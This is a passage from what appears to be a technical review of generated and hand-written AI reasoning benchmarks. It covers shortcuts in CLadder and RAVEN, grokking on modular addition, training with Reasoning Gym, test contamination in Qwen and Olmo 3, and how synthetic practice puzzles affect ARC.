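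The researchers take this as evidence that the models were not using the graph. However, the rest of a question often reveals much of it. One item in Xu and colleagues' study concerns a husband and wife who may each set an alarm, and asks whether the husband positively affects the alarm through his wife. It gives these probabilities:

| | Wife does not set it | Wife sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm rings if husband does not set it | 11% | 60% |
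| Alarm rings if husband sets it | 46% | 92% |

The wife sets the alarm 61% of the time if her husband does not, and 1% of the time if he does. To calculate his effect through her, we assume he does not set the alarm and change only her behaviour. The chance of ringing then falls from 0.61 × 0.60 + 0.39 × 0.11, or about 41%, to 0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.11, or about 11%, so the answer is no. A reader could work this out without seeing the graph, because the probabilities and the phrase "through wife" indicate which variable affects which.

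In simpler items, a model may assume a default graph. For example, someone who reads only that the alarm rings for 42% of one group and 66% of the other, and must answer yes or no, will reasonably assume that no hidden factor is involved. The shortened question has no certain answer, but this assumption will often give the same answer as the original graph.

#### Removing the numbers

Clarke and colleagues then removed the first probability, the second, or all the numerical information. Accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 percentage points above chance. They had expected it to fall to 50% in all three cases.

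That expectation was too low, because a solver missing one number can still use the other to guess better than chance. Suppose two probabilities can each take any value from 0% to 100% with equal likelihood, and a solver sees only the second. If it assumes that the second is larger whenever it is above 50%, and smaller otherwise, it will be right 75% of the time. The expectation was also too low because the answers to the 432 collider questions never depended on the numbers.

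A model can judge what is plausible without any numbers, just as most people would guess that smoking makes cancer more likely. Clarke and colleagues found that CLadder's settings reward such guesses because the effects in the "easy" questions consistently point in the same direction, so knowing the story is often enough to predict the answer. A model can use this shortcut without having seen CLadder.

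Yu and Zhou provide evidence that models use the names in the stories. They replaced names such as "smoking" with placeholders such as X<sub>1</sub>. On questions about interventions, average accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points in five small models and by 6.7 points in nine larger ones. The drop was 21.3 points for a story about vaccines and 12.1 for one about smoking, and it disappeared when the original names were nonsense words.

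Some of the drop may come from faulty rewriting. In the coffee item, the program replaced "drinking" in the question but left "drink" in the data, so the question no longer clearly referred to the same action. The models also had to answer immediately, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, lost only 3.2 points. In the audit, GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.1% on CLadder's nonsense-word questions and 95.2% on questions whose stories contradict common sense, so it can't have relied mainly on plausibility for those questions.

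#### What a model could ignore and what it does ignore

A model may use all the information when it is present and guess when some is missing. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on another task, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier that sees only the second sentence can often predict the label, because the writers left clues in it.

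Srikanth and Rudinger selected examples that simple models could solve from one part of the text, and edited the other part so that the correct label changed. They made 600 such examples, half of them from a related task. A model that relied on clues in the unedited part would have kept giving the old label. RoBERTa, a language model trained on the original data, usually took account of the edited part as well. It gave the new label in 75% to 90% of cases for most kinds of change, but in only 42% when the label changed from "neither" to "implies".

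The same method would suit CLadder better than deletion. Suppose 58% of treated patients recover and 72% of untreated patients do. If nothing influences both treatment and recovery, the treatment does harm. Now suppose that severely ill patients are more likely to receive it:

| | Mildly ill | Severely ill | All patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated (20% mild, 80% severe) | 90% recover | 50% recover | 58% recover |
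| Untreated (80% mild, 20% severe) | 80% recover | 40% recover | 72% recover |

The treatment now helps in both groups. If equal numbers of patients are treated and untreated, half of all patients are mildly ill, so 70% would recover if everyone were treated and 60% if nobody were. A generator could produce many pairs of questions with the same first two probabilities and opposite answers. A model that answers both questions in a pair correctly must be doing more than comparing the first two probabilities.

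Xu and colleagues also added irrelevant probabilities to CLadder questions, or ended them by telling the model to suppose that one of the numbers was different. Models did worse on the altered questions, which suggests that they could not apply the correct method reliably. But the changes also made the questions longer and harder, and some did not affect the answer. For example, in one version of the husband-and-wife item, the 60% becomes 46%, and the correct answer is still no.

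### Deleting single words

Clarke and colleagues also deleted one token at a time from questions about how likely an outcome is overall, and gave each version to GPT-5.2 100 times. The model answered one question correctly every time, but got it wrong almost every time when "hard" was deleted from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question with different names, it was right only 8% of the time, and deleting any one of many tokens raised that to nearly 100%.

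This is strong evidence that the model was not doing a stable calculation on these questions. The results seem to come from GPT-5.2 without reasoning, which scored 74.9% on this type of question, compared with 99.1% with reasoning. They may therefore provide little evidence about how the model reaches its higher score. We also can't tell from the model's sensitivity to a word where it learned the pattern behind that sensitivity, so the experiment better supports the claim that the model is brittle than the claim that it was exposed to CLadder.

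### CounterBench

A model that reasons about causes should be able to reason about them in questions from another generator too. Clarke and colleagues tested this with CounterBench (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,200 counterfactual questions with invented names. In one, Nuv causes Splee, Blen and Druk. The *absence* of Druk causes Plog, Plog causes Skrim, and either Skrim or Druk causes Zimb. Zimb causes Yurd, which causes Wrox. The question is whether Wrox would occur without Nuv and Splee.

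Without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs. Plog leads to Skrim, then Zimb, Yurd and Wrox, so the answer is yes. Two doctoral students with expertise in causal inference averaged 97.75% correct on a sample of 200 questions, which took them four hours.

In the audit, every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than chance. Their scores on CLadder and CounterBench differed by 29 to 44 percentage points. Clarke and colleagues conclude that success on CLadder does not generalise.

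A score near 50% can have other causes, however. Exactly half of CounterBench's answers are yes, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini did this on four of the five question types. Scores also depend on the prompt. GPT-4o scored 52.8% with an ordinary prompt, 75.8% with a step-by-step prompt from Jin and colleagues, and 89.4% with a more detailed procedure that Chen and colleagues designed. The audit asked for one-word answers, and GPT-4o scored 52.2%, almost the same as with the ordinary prompt.

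GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol stayed near chance even when they could reason before answering, so the request for a one-word answer doesn't explain those scores. They may have interpreted the questions in a way the answer key doesn't assume. "Nuv causes Druk" does not strictly mean that Druk never occurs without Nuv, and a model that allows for other causes could systematically give different answers from the key. Counting each model's yes and no answers would help distinguish this from poor reasoning.

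#### The random forest on CounterBench

The random forest scored 79.1% on CounterBench. It cannot follow a chain of causes, so CounterBench must have surface patterns of its own. These may come from the words "not" and "or", which are among the forest's features. If the rules form a simple chain of positive causes, removing the first cause removes the last effect, and the answer is no. A yes therefore often requires a "not" or an alternative cause somewhere in the rules.

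Training on 4,000 CLadder examples also raised the four open language models' CounterBench scores from about 50% to between 59% and 72%. This weakens the audit's main explanation, because if commercial models owed their CLadder scores to the same kind of exposure, one would expect them to score above chance on CounterBench too. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem and suggest that the commercial models do not rely on the same transferable features as the forest and the trained models.

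The audit makes a convincing case that a high score on CLadder is not enough to demonstrate formal causal reasoning, since a solver can score 87% without it. The audit is less convincing about whether the best models reached their scores through patterns specific to CLadder, which remains an open question.

### Why earlier checks missed the shortcut

In one of two earlier checks that had made CLadder look sound, Jin and colleagues replaced the nouns in their questions with nonsense words and found almost no change in performance. This was a reasonable test of whether models depend on knowledge about smoking or coffee. But it left the numbers and the words "increase" and "decrease" in place, so comparing the first two probabilities predicted the answers as well as before.

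In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) looked for shortcuts in 19 benchmarks. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. The researchers trained simple classifiers mainly on how often each word or pair of neighbouring words occurred in a question. On nine benchmarks, the classifiers' predictions matched the correct answers clearly more often than chance would explain. According to Clarke and colleagues, CLadder was among the least vulnerable.

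A classifier that counts words could hardly have found the shortcut, because word counts show that 42% and 66% both occur, but not which comes first or which is larger. Even with that information, it would have had trouble using the shortcut, because it added up the evidence from each feature separately. A larger second number means yes in an "increase" question and no in a "decrease" question, so if both wordings are equally common, neither feature predicts the answer by itself. A random forest can combine the two features by testing one and then the other.

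Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, had already warned against reading too much into a failed baseline. They built datasets with trivial patterns that no classifier could detect from only part of the input. A simple classifier can prove that a shortcut exists by succeeding, but its failure rules out only the shortcuts it could represent.

### RAVEN and I-RAVEN

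RAVEN, an older generated test released in 2019, had a shortcut in its answer options. It imitates a well-known human intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the solver chooses among eight options. The generator made each of the seven wrong options by changing one attribute of the correct picture.

Suppose the answer is a large black triangle. The wrong options might be a small and a medium black triangle, a large grey and a large white triangle, and a large black circle, square and pentagon. Of the eight options, six are large, six are black and five are triangles. A solver can find the answer without looking at the grid by combining the most common size, colour and shape. Researchers confirmed the fault by training networks on the options alone, and these networks scored far above the 12.5% expected from guessing.

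I-RAVEN, published in 2021, keeps the puzzles but changes how the generator makes the options. The generator starts with the correct picture and makes a copy with one attribute changed, such as white instead of black. It then copies both pictures with a second attribute changed, and all four with a third. In the example, this gives every combination of large or small, black or white, and triangle or circle. Each value occurs four times, so the most common values no longer identify the answer, and the accuracy of networks given only the options falls to about chance.

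This repair worked because the fault was in a single step of the generator. Patterns in the data itself can be harder to remove. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) studied simulated data used to test algorithms that try to recover a causal graph from measurements. In typical simulations, each variable adds its own noise to that of its causes, so variance tends to increase from causes to effects. A simple method that uses this pattern performed as well as some advanced algorithms. Rescaling every variable to the same variance removes the pattern, but the researchers found that it leaves another pattern in how the variables vary together.

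### Three remedies

Clarke and colleagues propose three ways to avoid such problems. One is to build a generator so faithful to its subject that any patterns it leaves also hold in the real world, but they think this is unlikely to work unless the data come directly from real systems. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) gives a more general reason to doubt this approach. In generated logic problems, even the number of rules helps to predict whether a statement follows from them, because adding rules can make more statements provable but never fewer. This pattern comes from logic itself rather than from a careless generator, and there are too many such features for anyone to identify them all.

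Designers can also keep the generator and its output private, so models can't learn their patterns in training. The audit's example is a 2016 competition for causal inference methods, described in *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference* (2017). The researchers who created the test data were separate from the 30 competitors. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) uses the competition to evaluate language models, and notes that the organisers never released the participants' code, which reduces the risk of contamination. But secrecy hides patterns without removing them, and it prevents outsiders from finding faults like those in CLadder.

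If neither approach is practical, Clarke and colleagues recommend always comparing language models with a simpler model trained on the same public data. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends that designers do this before releasing a benchmark. They divide the items into parts, train a simple model on all but one, and test it on the one left out, so that no prediction uses the item's own answer.

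Designers should report this baseline separately for each type of question. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 45 percentage points above the random forest on CLadder's questions with fixed rules, but 10 points below it on questions about the effect of X on those who did X. Neither difference is visible in the overall scores, 94.7% and 86.8%.

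## Training on the generator: modular addition and Reasoning Gym

A generator can produce a question that no model has seen, but a model may have trained on thousands of others from the same program. What a correct answer shows then depends on what the model learned from those questions, as the experiments with exposure to CLadder illustrate. Outsiders can rarely check what a commercial model trained on. Small networks are easier to study because researchers can train them from scratch and know every question they have seen.

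### Modular addition

Addition modulo 113 keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 is 37. The numbers 0 to 112 give 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, few enough to list in a table.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tables like this one. They replaced every number with an arbitrary symbol, so a network could not tell from the symbols that 4 comes after 3 and had to learn everything from the equations. They trained on a random part of each table and tested on the rest.

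The networks often memorised first and found the rule much later, which the researchers called *grokking*. One network, trained on half the table for division modulo 97, got nearly all of its training equations right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it improved very little until about step 100,000 and needed almost a million steps to get nearly everything right.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined the inside of a network that learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the table, or about 3,830 pairs. They divided its training into three phases:

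| Passes through the training data | Training pairs | Held-out pairs | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Accuracy rises to 100% | Low accuracy | It memorises the pairs |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | 100% | Low accuracy | A general method forms |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | 100% | Accuracy rises to nearly 100% | The memorised answers disappear |

#### The method inside the network

The general method treats numbers as rotations, like hours on a clock face. On an ordinary clock, 9 o'clock is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 hours is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network does the same in three steps:

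1. It converts the numbers a and b into the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number.
2. It combines the angles with identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only if c is correct.

The network adds up the results for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With a single value, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. For k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high gets a cosine of 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The unweighted average of that wrong answer's cosines over all five values is only 0.28.

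Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any of the five components made the predictions much worse, while deleting everything else made them slightly better. This is much stronger evidence that the network learned a rule than a test score would be. The same technique revealed the middle phase, during which deleting the five components increasingly damaged the answers on the training pairs. The network was therefore already relying on the general method while its test accuracy was still low.

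The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the standard explanation as a competition between the memorised answers and the general method. *Weight decay*, a training setting that pushes a network's weights towards zero, favours the general method because it needs smaller weights. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without weight decay or a similar constraint. But Power and colleagues' slow division run used no weight decay, so weight decay can't be the only cause. Networks can also learn a rule without the delay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) eliminated the delay on generated data and produced it on images, ordinary language and molecules.

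#### What the held-out pairs test

Some held-out pairs are training pairs in reverse order. If 5 + 9 is in the training data, 9 + 5 is easy for a network that ignores order. With 30% of the table in training, a program that stores the training pairs and looks up each question in reverse would answer about 30% of the held-out pairs correctly. This can't explain a score near 100%, but a designer could avoid the problem by keeping each pair and its reverse on the same side of the split.

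A network can also fit its training items perfectly without learning the rule. For the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, Power and colleagues' networks did not generalise within the training time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table. Each network that did generalise had learned one operation on one set of symbols, and the test did not require it to handle a new symbol, a different modulus or another operation.

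### ROTE: reproducing a known pattern

Held-out pairs require an answer that the network has not seen. In *ROTE*, Chen, Güttel and Mozaffari (2026) instead tested whether networks could continue a repeating pattern they had already seen. They generated a block of random letters, repeated it until the sequence had 3,500 symbols, and held back the last 100. They trained separate networks on each sequence. Each network then had to predict the missing symbols one at a time, using its own earlier predictions as input, and succeeded only if all 100 were right.

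The generator controls the block's complexity with LZW, a compression method that replaces repeated fragments with codes. For example, LZW splits AABAB into A, A, B and AB, so this block has a complexity of four codes. As complexity rose from 10 to 70 codes, average accuracy in predicting the next symbol fell from 99.9% to 92.2%. Accuracy rose again at 90 codes, so complexity measured this way does not fully determine difficulty.

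The best type of network was a GRU, which reads one symbol at a time and updates a running memory. It continued 92.5% of the sequences exactly, compared with 61.3% for an ordinary transformer. The period program from earlier in this report, which only looks for repeats, would get 100%, because even the longest block has 365 symbols and repeats at least nine times before the end. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures whether a network can reproduce a known pattern, not whether it can discover a rule.

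Transformers do not always score this low. In a smaller comparison on sequences with 90 codes, where every network had about 200,000 parameters, the transformer continued seven of eight sequences exactly. A network can therefore fail on a generator's output for reasons that have little to do with how new or abstract the task is.

### How Reasoning Gym works

Developers now use generators to train language models as well as to test them. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public library of over 100 generators for this purpose. Each comes with a *checker*, a program that scores answers. One task shows the sequence 8, 14, 20, 26, 32, 38, 44 and asks for the next number, which is 50. Others involve algebra, logic puzzles, small sudokus and routes through a grid. Some generators imitate ARC, the subject of the next section.

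The library supplies questions and scores for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts:

1. The generator produces a question.
2. The model writes several answers.
3. The checker gives each answer up to 1 point for being correct, plus 0.2 for using the right format.
4. The training algorithm makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

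Unlike training on solved examples, this method shows the model only scores, so it has to find its own way to the answer. *RLVE* (2025) describes a similar library of 400 tasks. It notes that a sorting program would sort a list far more reliably than a language model, but the aim is for the model to learn the reasoning involved.

Stojanovski and colleagues write that no two items from their generators are identical, and that this removes concerns about memorisation. The first claim is false for some tasks. By default, the prime factorisation task draws a number from 2 to 1,000, so it has only 999 possible questions. A repeat is more likely than not after about 38 questions, and a model could memorise all 999 answers. Many other tasks have far more possible items, but the items within each task still share a rule.

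The library's difficulty settings often change the length of the problem. For example, the harder version of one matrix task uses grids with 25 to 50 rows instead of 3 to 10. The reasoning model o3-mini scored about 26 percentage points lower on algorithmic tasks at the hard settings than at the easy ones. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that models may be applying solution templates instead of reasoning robustly, but small errors that add up over a longer problem could also cause the drop.

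#### The same items in 14 languages

*Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (Dobler, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) makes 94 tasks available in 14 languages, including English, by translating their templates. The same *seed*, a number that fixes the generator's random choices, produces the same problem in every language. This makes the library a matched design, like the letter-string tests with different alphabets.

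At an easy setting, Qwen3-14B scored 54.2% in English and 40.9% in Swahili. English was the best language for only eight of 13 models, although Dobler and colleagues describe it as consistently the best. The checker also accounts for some of the differences between languages. It marked some Qwen3 models wrong when they worked out the right answer to a German question but wrote "green" instead of "grün".

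Translation also exposed an ambiguity in the original library. One question asks how long a database query took if it started on 05/12/2013 and ended on 06/12/2013. The answer key gives 31 days, which assumes the American date format, but a European reader would answer one day. Training on such items rewards a model for guessing which convention the checker uses.

### How far the gains carried over

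Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on some tasks and tested it on others. They also trained a Llama model of similar size on mathematical tasks. The table shows some of their results. MATH, like GSM8K, is a public collection of mathematics problems.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several algebra tasks | A different algebra task | 5.0% | 16.7% |
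| Several games | A different game | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Algorithmic tasks | Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Algorithmic tasks | Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| Logic | Games | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Algebra | Tasks that imitate ARC | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| Mathematical tasks | GSM8K | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Mathematical tasks | MATH | 48.5% | 58.2% |
| Mathematical tasks (Llama) | MATH | 45.1% | 46.2% |

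The researchers conclude that the training develops reasoning skills that extend well beyond the tasks it uses. The large gains in algebra and geometry are real evidence that some skills carried over. The researchers also take the 3.3% gain on the held-out game as a sign of an entirely new capability, but this is much weaker evidence because it amounts to fewer than two of the 50 test problems.

It is less clear what carried over. Training on games raised algebra scores by 22 points but barely helped with another game. A skill specific to games would probably have helped more with the other game than with algebra, so the model may have learned something more general, such as working through a problem before answering or giving the answer in a form the checker recognises. Training a second model with rewards for format alone would help separate these explanations.

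The categories also overlap. The library's overview lists sums, greatest common divisors and prime factorisation as algorithmic tasks, while the multilingual version classes them as arithmetic. Some of the apparent transfer between categories could therefore be transfer between similar tasks.

On the public benchmarks, only Qwen's 9.7-point gain on MATH is clearly more than chance. The half-point gain on GSM8K and Llama's gain on MATH are both well within the margin of error. Training that taught general mathematical reasoning should probably have helped both models, so the difference between them needs an explanation.

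### Random rewards and freshly generated arithmetic

Other researchers had found that Qwen models improve on public mathematics tests even when trained with random rewards, while Llama models gain little or nothing. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) investigated whether Qwen had already seen the tests during its original training.

The researchers first gave models the opening 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the problems and answered 2.0% correctly. This is convincing evidence that Qwen's training data contained MATH-500 problems.

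Wu and colleagues then wrote a generator, RandomCalculation, for problems that could not have been in the data. It combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and their fractions, squares and cubes, into calculations with 1 to 20 steps. The answers often have many decimals, so a model would almost never get a reward for being exactly right. The researchers therefore gave partial credit. If the model's answer is a and the correct answer is b, the reward is

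r = 1 − ½ min(|a − b|, 1) − ½ min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

(This omits a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) If the correct answer is 8,586 and the model writes 8,600, the first penalty is the full 0.5 and the second is less than 0.001, so the reward is about 0.5.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 700 problems and tested on 300 others, separately for 5-step and 10-step calculations. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards it did not improve reliably, and with inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers, it quickly got worse.

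The researchers conclude that random rewards helped Qwen recall memorised answers rather than reason better. The results support this, but the two tests differ in more than contamination. MATH-500 has varied word problems and RandomCalculation has long sums, so random rewards might encourage a habit that helps only on MATH-500. New problems written in the style of MATH-500 would be a closer comparison. Part of the original gain also came from format. The untrained model scored much higher without the markers that normally surround a chat message, and training largely raised its score to that level.

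Contamination could also explain why Reasoning Gym training helped Qwen on MATH and hardly helped Llama. However, Wu and colleagues tested larger Qwen models than the one Stojanovski and colleagues trained. They also found that Qwen learned more than Llama from correct rewards on the fresh arithmetic, so Qwen may also have learned more from Reasoning Gym. Deciding between these explanations would require a test on new mathematics problems instead of MATH.

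Newly generated arithmetic problems were the right way to show that Qwen could improve without relying on stored answers. They don't show that the improvement extends beyond such calculations, because the training and test problems came from the same generator.

### Near-duplicates in meaning

Exact copies are only one way for training data to prepare a model for a test. Spiesberger and colleagues, whose definition of a semantic duplicate covers any two items with the same logical structure, searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training data in three steps:

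1. They converted every text and every test item into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together.
2. For each test item, they selected training texts from the closest 0.1%.
3. They asked a language model whether each selected text was a semantic duplicate, and had a stronger model check the positive answers.

On 190 hand-labelled items, the first model wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates, but it missed up to 30% of one type of duplicate. The search also covered only 1% of the text from the first and largest stage of training. The real number of duplicates is therefore probably higher than reported.

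Their training experiments show that similar subject matter alone does little to improve accuracy. Training on texts that had similar embeddings but were not duplicates left Olmo 3's accuracy on unseen mysteries almost unchanged, at 65% to 69%, whereas training on rewritten MuSR mysteries improved it.

On MBPP, the set of beginner-level programming tasks, exact copies and rewritten versions had different effects:

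| Training data | Problems in the training data | Other MBPP problems | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Rewritten versions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

The exact copies mostly helped with the copied problems, as one would expect from memorisation. The rewritten versions helped less with those problems, but the gain extended to the other MBPP problems and to HumanEval, a separate programming test. Spiesberger and colleagues call gains that stay within one benchmark *shallow generalization*. That description fits MuSR better than MBPP, where the model seems to have learned something useful for programming generally.

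#### A realistic amount of exposure

The researchers estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given MBPP problem. They trained three models on 9,500 ordinary examples and 500 rewritten mysteries, four for each of 125 MuSR items. These models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than models trained only on ordinary examples when tested on another 125 mysteries that had no duplicates in the data. For Olmo 3, part of the difference came from the comparison model, whose score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth pass through the data.

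The amount of duplicate data is realistic for each duplicated mystery, but perhaps not for the unseen ones. Training on all 500 rewritten mysteries, which made up 5% of the training data, can improve accuracy on an unseen mystery, whereas the search found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo 3's real data. The experiment shows that a fairly small share of similar items can raise a score by 10 points, but it provides less evidence about how much such items have raised actual benchmark scores.

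Spiesberger and colleagues recommend benchmarks that keep sampling new items, because these are harder to duplicate. New items would prevent exact copies, but their MuSR results show that after training on items with the same structure, a model can gain just as much on new ones.

### Three degrees of novelty

A "new" item can be new to a model in three different ways:

- **New items from a known generator.** A model has trained on DYDYDY and must continue KRKRKR. Only the sampled values are new.
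- **A new generator of a known kind.** A model has trained on alternating letters and must continue a repeating pattern of coloured shapes that another program produced. The wording and the details of the rule are new, but a familiar method works.
- **A new kind of rule.** A model has trained on repetition and counting, and must continue a sequence in which each number records how often the previous one has appeared. It has to find a method that its training did not supply.

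Success on new items from a known generator can reflect a real rule, as in modular addition, but the model may have found that rule over thousands of training items, so its score is weak evidence of whether it could find another. For instance, models trained on KoLMogorov Test sequences did very well on new sequences from the same generator and very badly on real data. The held-out tasks in Reasoning Gym test transfer to a new generator of a known kind. Gains on these tasks ranged from nearly 12 points in algebra to 2 points in tasks that require finding rules from examples.

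Two rules with different descriptions may have the same structure, so it can be hard to tell whether a rule is of a new kind. Power and colleagues give the example of addition modulo 96 and multiplication of the non-zero numbers modulo 97. Once arbitrary symbols replace the numbers, the two operations' tables are identical except for the names of the symbols. A network that has learned one operation may therefore learn the other more easily than its name suggests.

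Keeping a generator private protects against training on its own items, but not against training on another program that produces the same kind of problem. Public libraries contain hundreds of problem generators, so a private generator of number sequences or grid puzzles is probably, at best, a new generator of a known kind. Even the protection for its own items can weaken with use, because anyone who tests a model through a company's service has to send the company the questions.

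To test a model on a new kind of rule, designers have to invent one, whether or not they publish the generator. A public generator can provide such a test for models whose training ended before its release, if nothing similar was available earlier. For later models, designers would need to search the training data for similar tasks, which they can do for an open model such as Olmo 3 but not for most commercial ones.

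## ARC: abstraction tasks written by hand

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a collection of puzzles that people wrote one at a time, each with its own rule. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A generated test usually gives a model new items that follow a familiar rule, whereas ARC is meant to test whether a solver can work out a rule it has never met, the greatest of the degrees of novelty described in the last section. (SuperARC, the compression test discussed earlier, is a separate test by other researchers.)

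Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average. A single rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must apply this rule to a new grid and draw the result, including working out its height and width. Grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. A grid of 9 by 10 cells, about the median size, can be coloured in 10<sup>90</sup> ways, so blind guessing has almost no chance of success, unlike on CLadder's yes/no questions.

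In one puzzle from ConceptARC, a later and simpler collection in ARC's format, each input grid shows several coloured shapes at different heights. The output is the same grid without the highest and lowest shapes. The size, colour and number of shapes vary between input-output pairs, but most people would solve the puzzle at a glance.

### Why Chollet wanted tasks that nobody could generate

Chollet argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can "buy" skill with enough training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights and averages in his full formula, a task contributes

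skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

*Priors* are what the system knows before it starts learning the task, and *experience* is what it sees while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the test situations go beyond that information. If two systems reach the same skill at a task of the same difficulty, but one needed twice as much prior knowledge and experience in total, the one that needed twice as much gets half the credit.

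Unlimited practice items would undermine such a measure. Chollet writes that a benchmark "should avoid tasks for which new data can be generated at will", and that nobody should be able to practise for it in advance. He chose puzzles for ARC that he thought would be hard to produce artificially. He also limited the knowledge they require to what he considers close to innate in people, such as the idea of an object and basic geometry.

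Designers of generated tests value a generator because it can always produce an item that no model has stored. Chollet objects that it can also produce as many practice items as a developer wants. The two positions concern different risks, since fresh items protect against stored answers, while a shortage of practice items protects against a model learning the rules in advance.

Writing puzzles by hand keeps the supply small. The original ARC has 1,000 puzzles. Chollet published 800 of them and kept 200 private. The published puzzles are as open to contamination as any other public test set.

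### Generators that imitate the puzzles

Researchers have since ended the shortage of practice items by generating more automatically. RE-ARC, which Michael Hodel released in 2024, has a separate program to generate new examples for each of the 400 public training puzzles. For the puzzle about the highest and lowest shapes, for instance, a generator could choose the number of shapes and their sizes, colours and positions at random, then delete two of the shapes to make the answer. Other researchers have generated variations of programs that solve known puzzles, which produces new rules as well as new grids.

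Researchers use these programs mainly for training. *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes using RE-ARC to give a network the prior knowledge that ARC assumes, before measuring how efficiently it learns. This is a reasonable way to study learning, but it also shows that ARC can no longer control how much a system has practised, as originally planned, because anyone can generate practice items.

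The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run competitions on these tests, explains in its report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) how developers could do this on a much larger scale:

1. Ask a language model to invent puzzles in the same style.
2. Have it solve them, and check the solutions with a program.
3. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions.
4. Repeat, for up to millions of puzzles.

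With enough practice puzzles, most of the private puzzles would resemble ones the model had already solved, even if nobody had leaked them. The Foundation believes this has happened with leading models, whether or not their developers intended it. Its evidence is a passage of reasoning by Gemini 3 Deep Think, which called the number 3 green and 6 magenta. ARC files use the same color code, but the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC.

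The passage is good evidence that Gemini had seen ARC material, but much weaker evidence that it had trained on millions of imitations, since the code also appears in public files and in papers about ARC. The Foundation still sensibly concludes that designers should make the private puzzles different in kind from the public ones.

### Scores on the grid puzzles

The Foundation now calls the original collection ARC-AGI-1. Its successor, ARC-AGI-2, was released in March 2025 and keeps the same format but requires more steps of reasoning. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* report, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

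The best systems took four years to get from about 20% to 88% on ARC-AGI-1, and one year to get from 24% to 91% on ARC-AGI-2:

| Test | Year | Method | Score on hidden puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Search through combinations of hand-written operations | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Language model with extra training on each puzzle's examples | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Preview of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model | 88% |
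| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Winning entry, by the team NVARC | 24.03% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2026 | Winning entry, by Yi-Chia Chen | 91.25% |

The o3 result comes from a different set of hidden puzzles than the competition results above it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that NVARC scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. The Foundation released the 2026 results on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the competition's main prize, and that all the winning systems can run offline.

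The test puzzles were hidden, so these scores rule out memorized exact answers much better than scores on a public file would. They are less informative about how much each system worked out for itself. ARC Prize describes NVARC's winning system as driven by synthetic data, so its developers had trained it on the kind of material that Chollet hoped to exclude.

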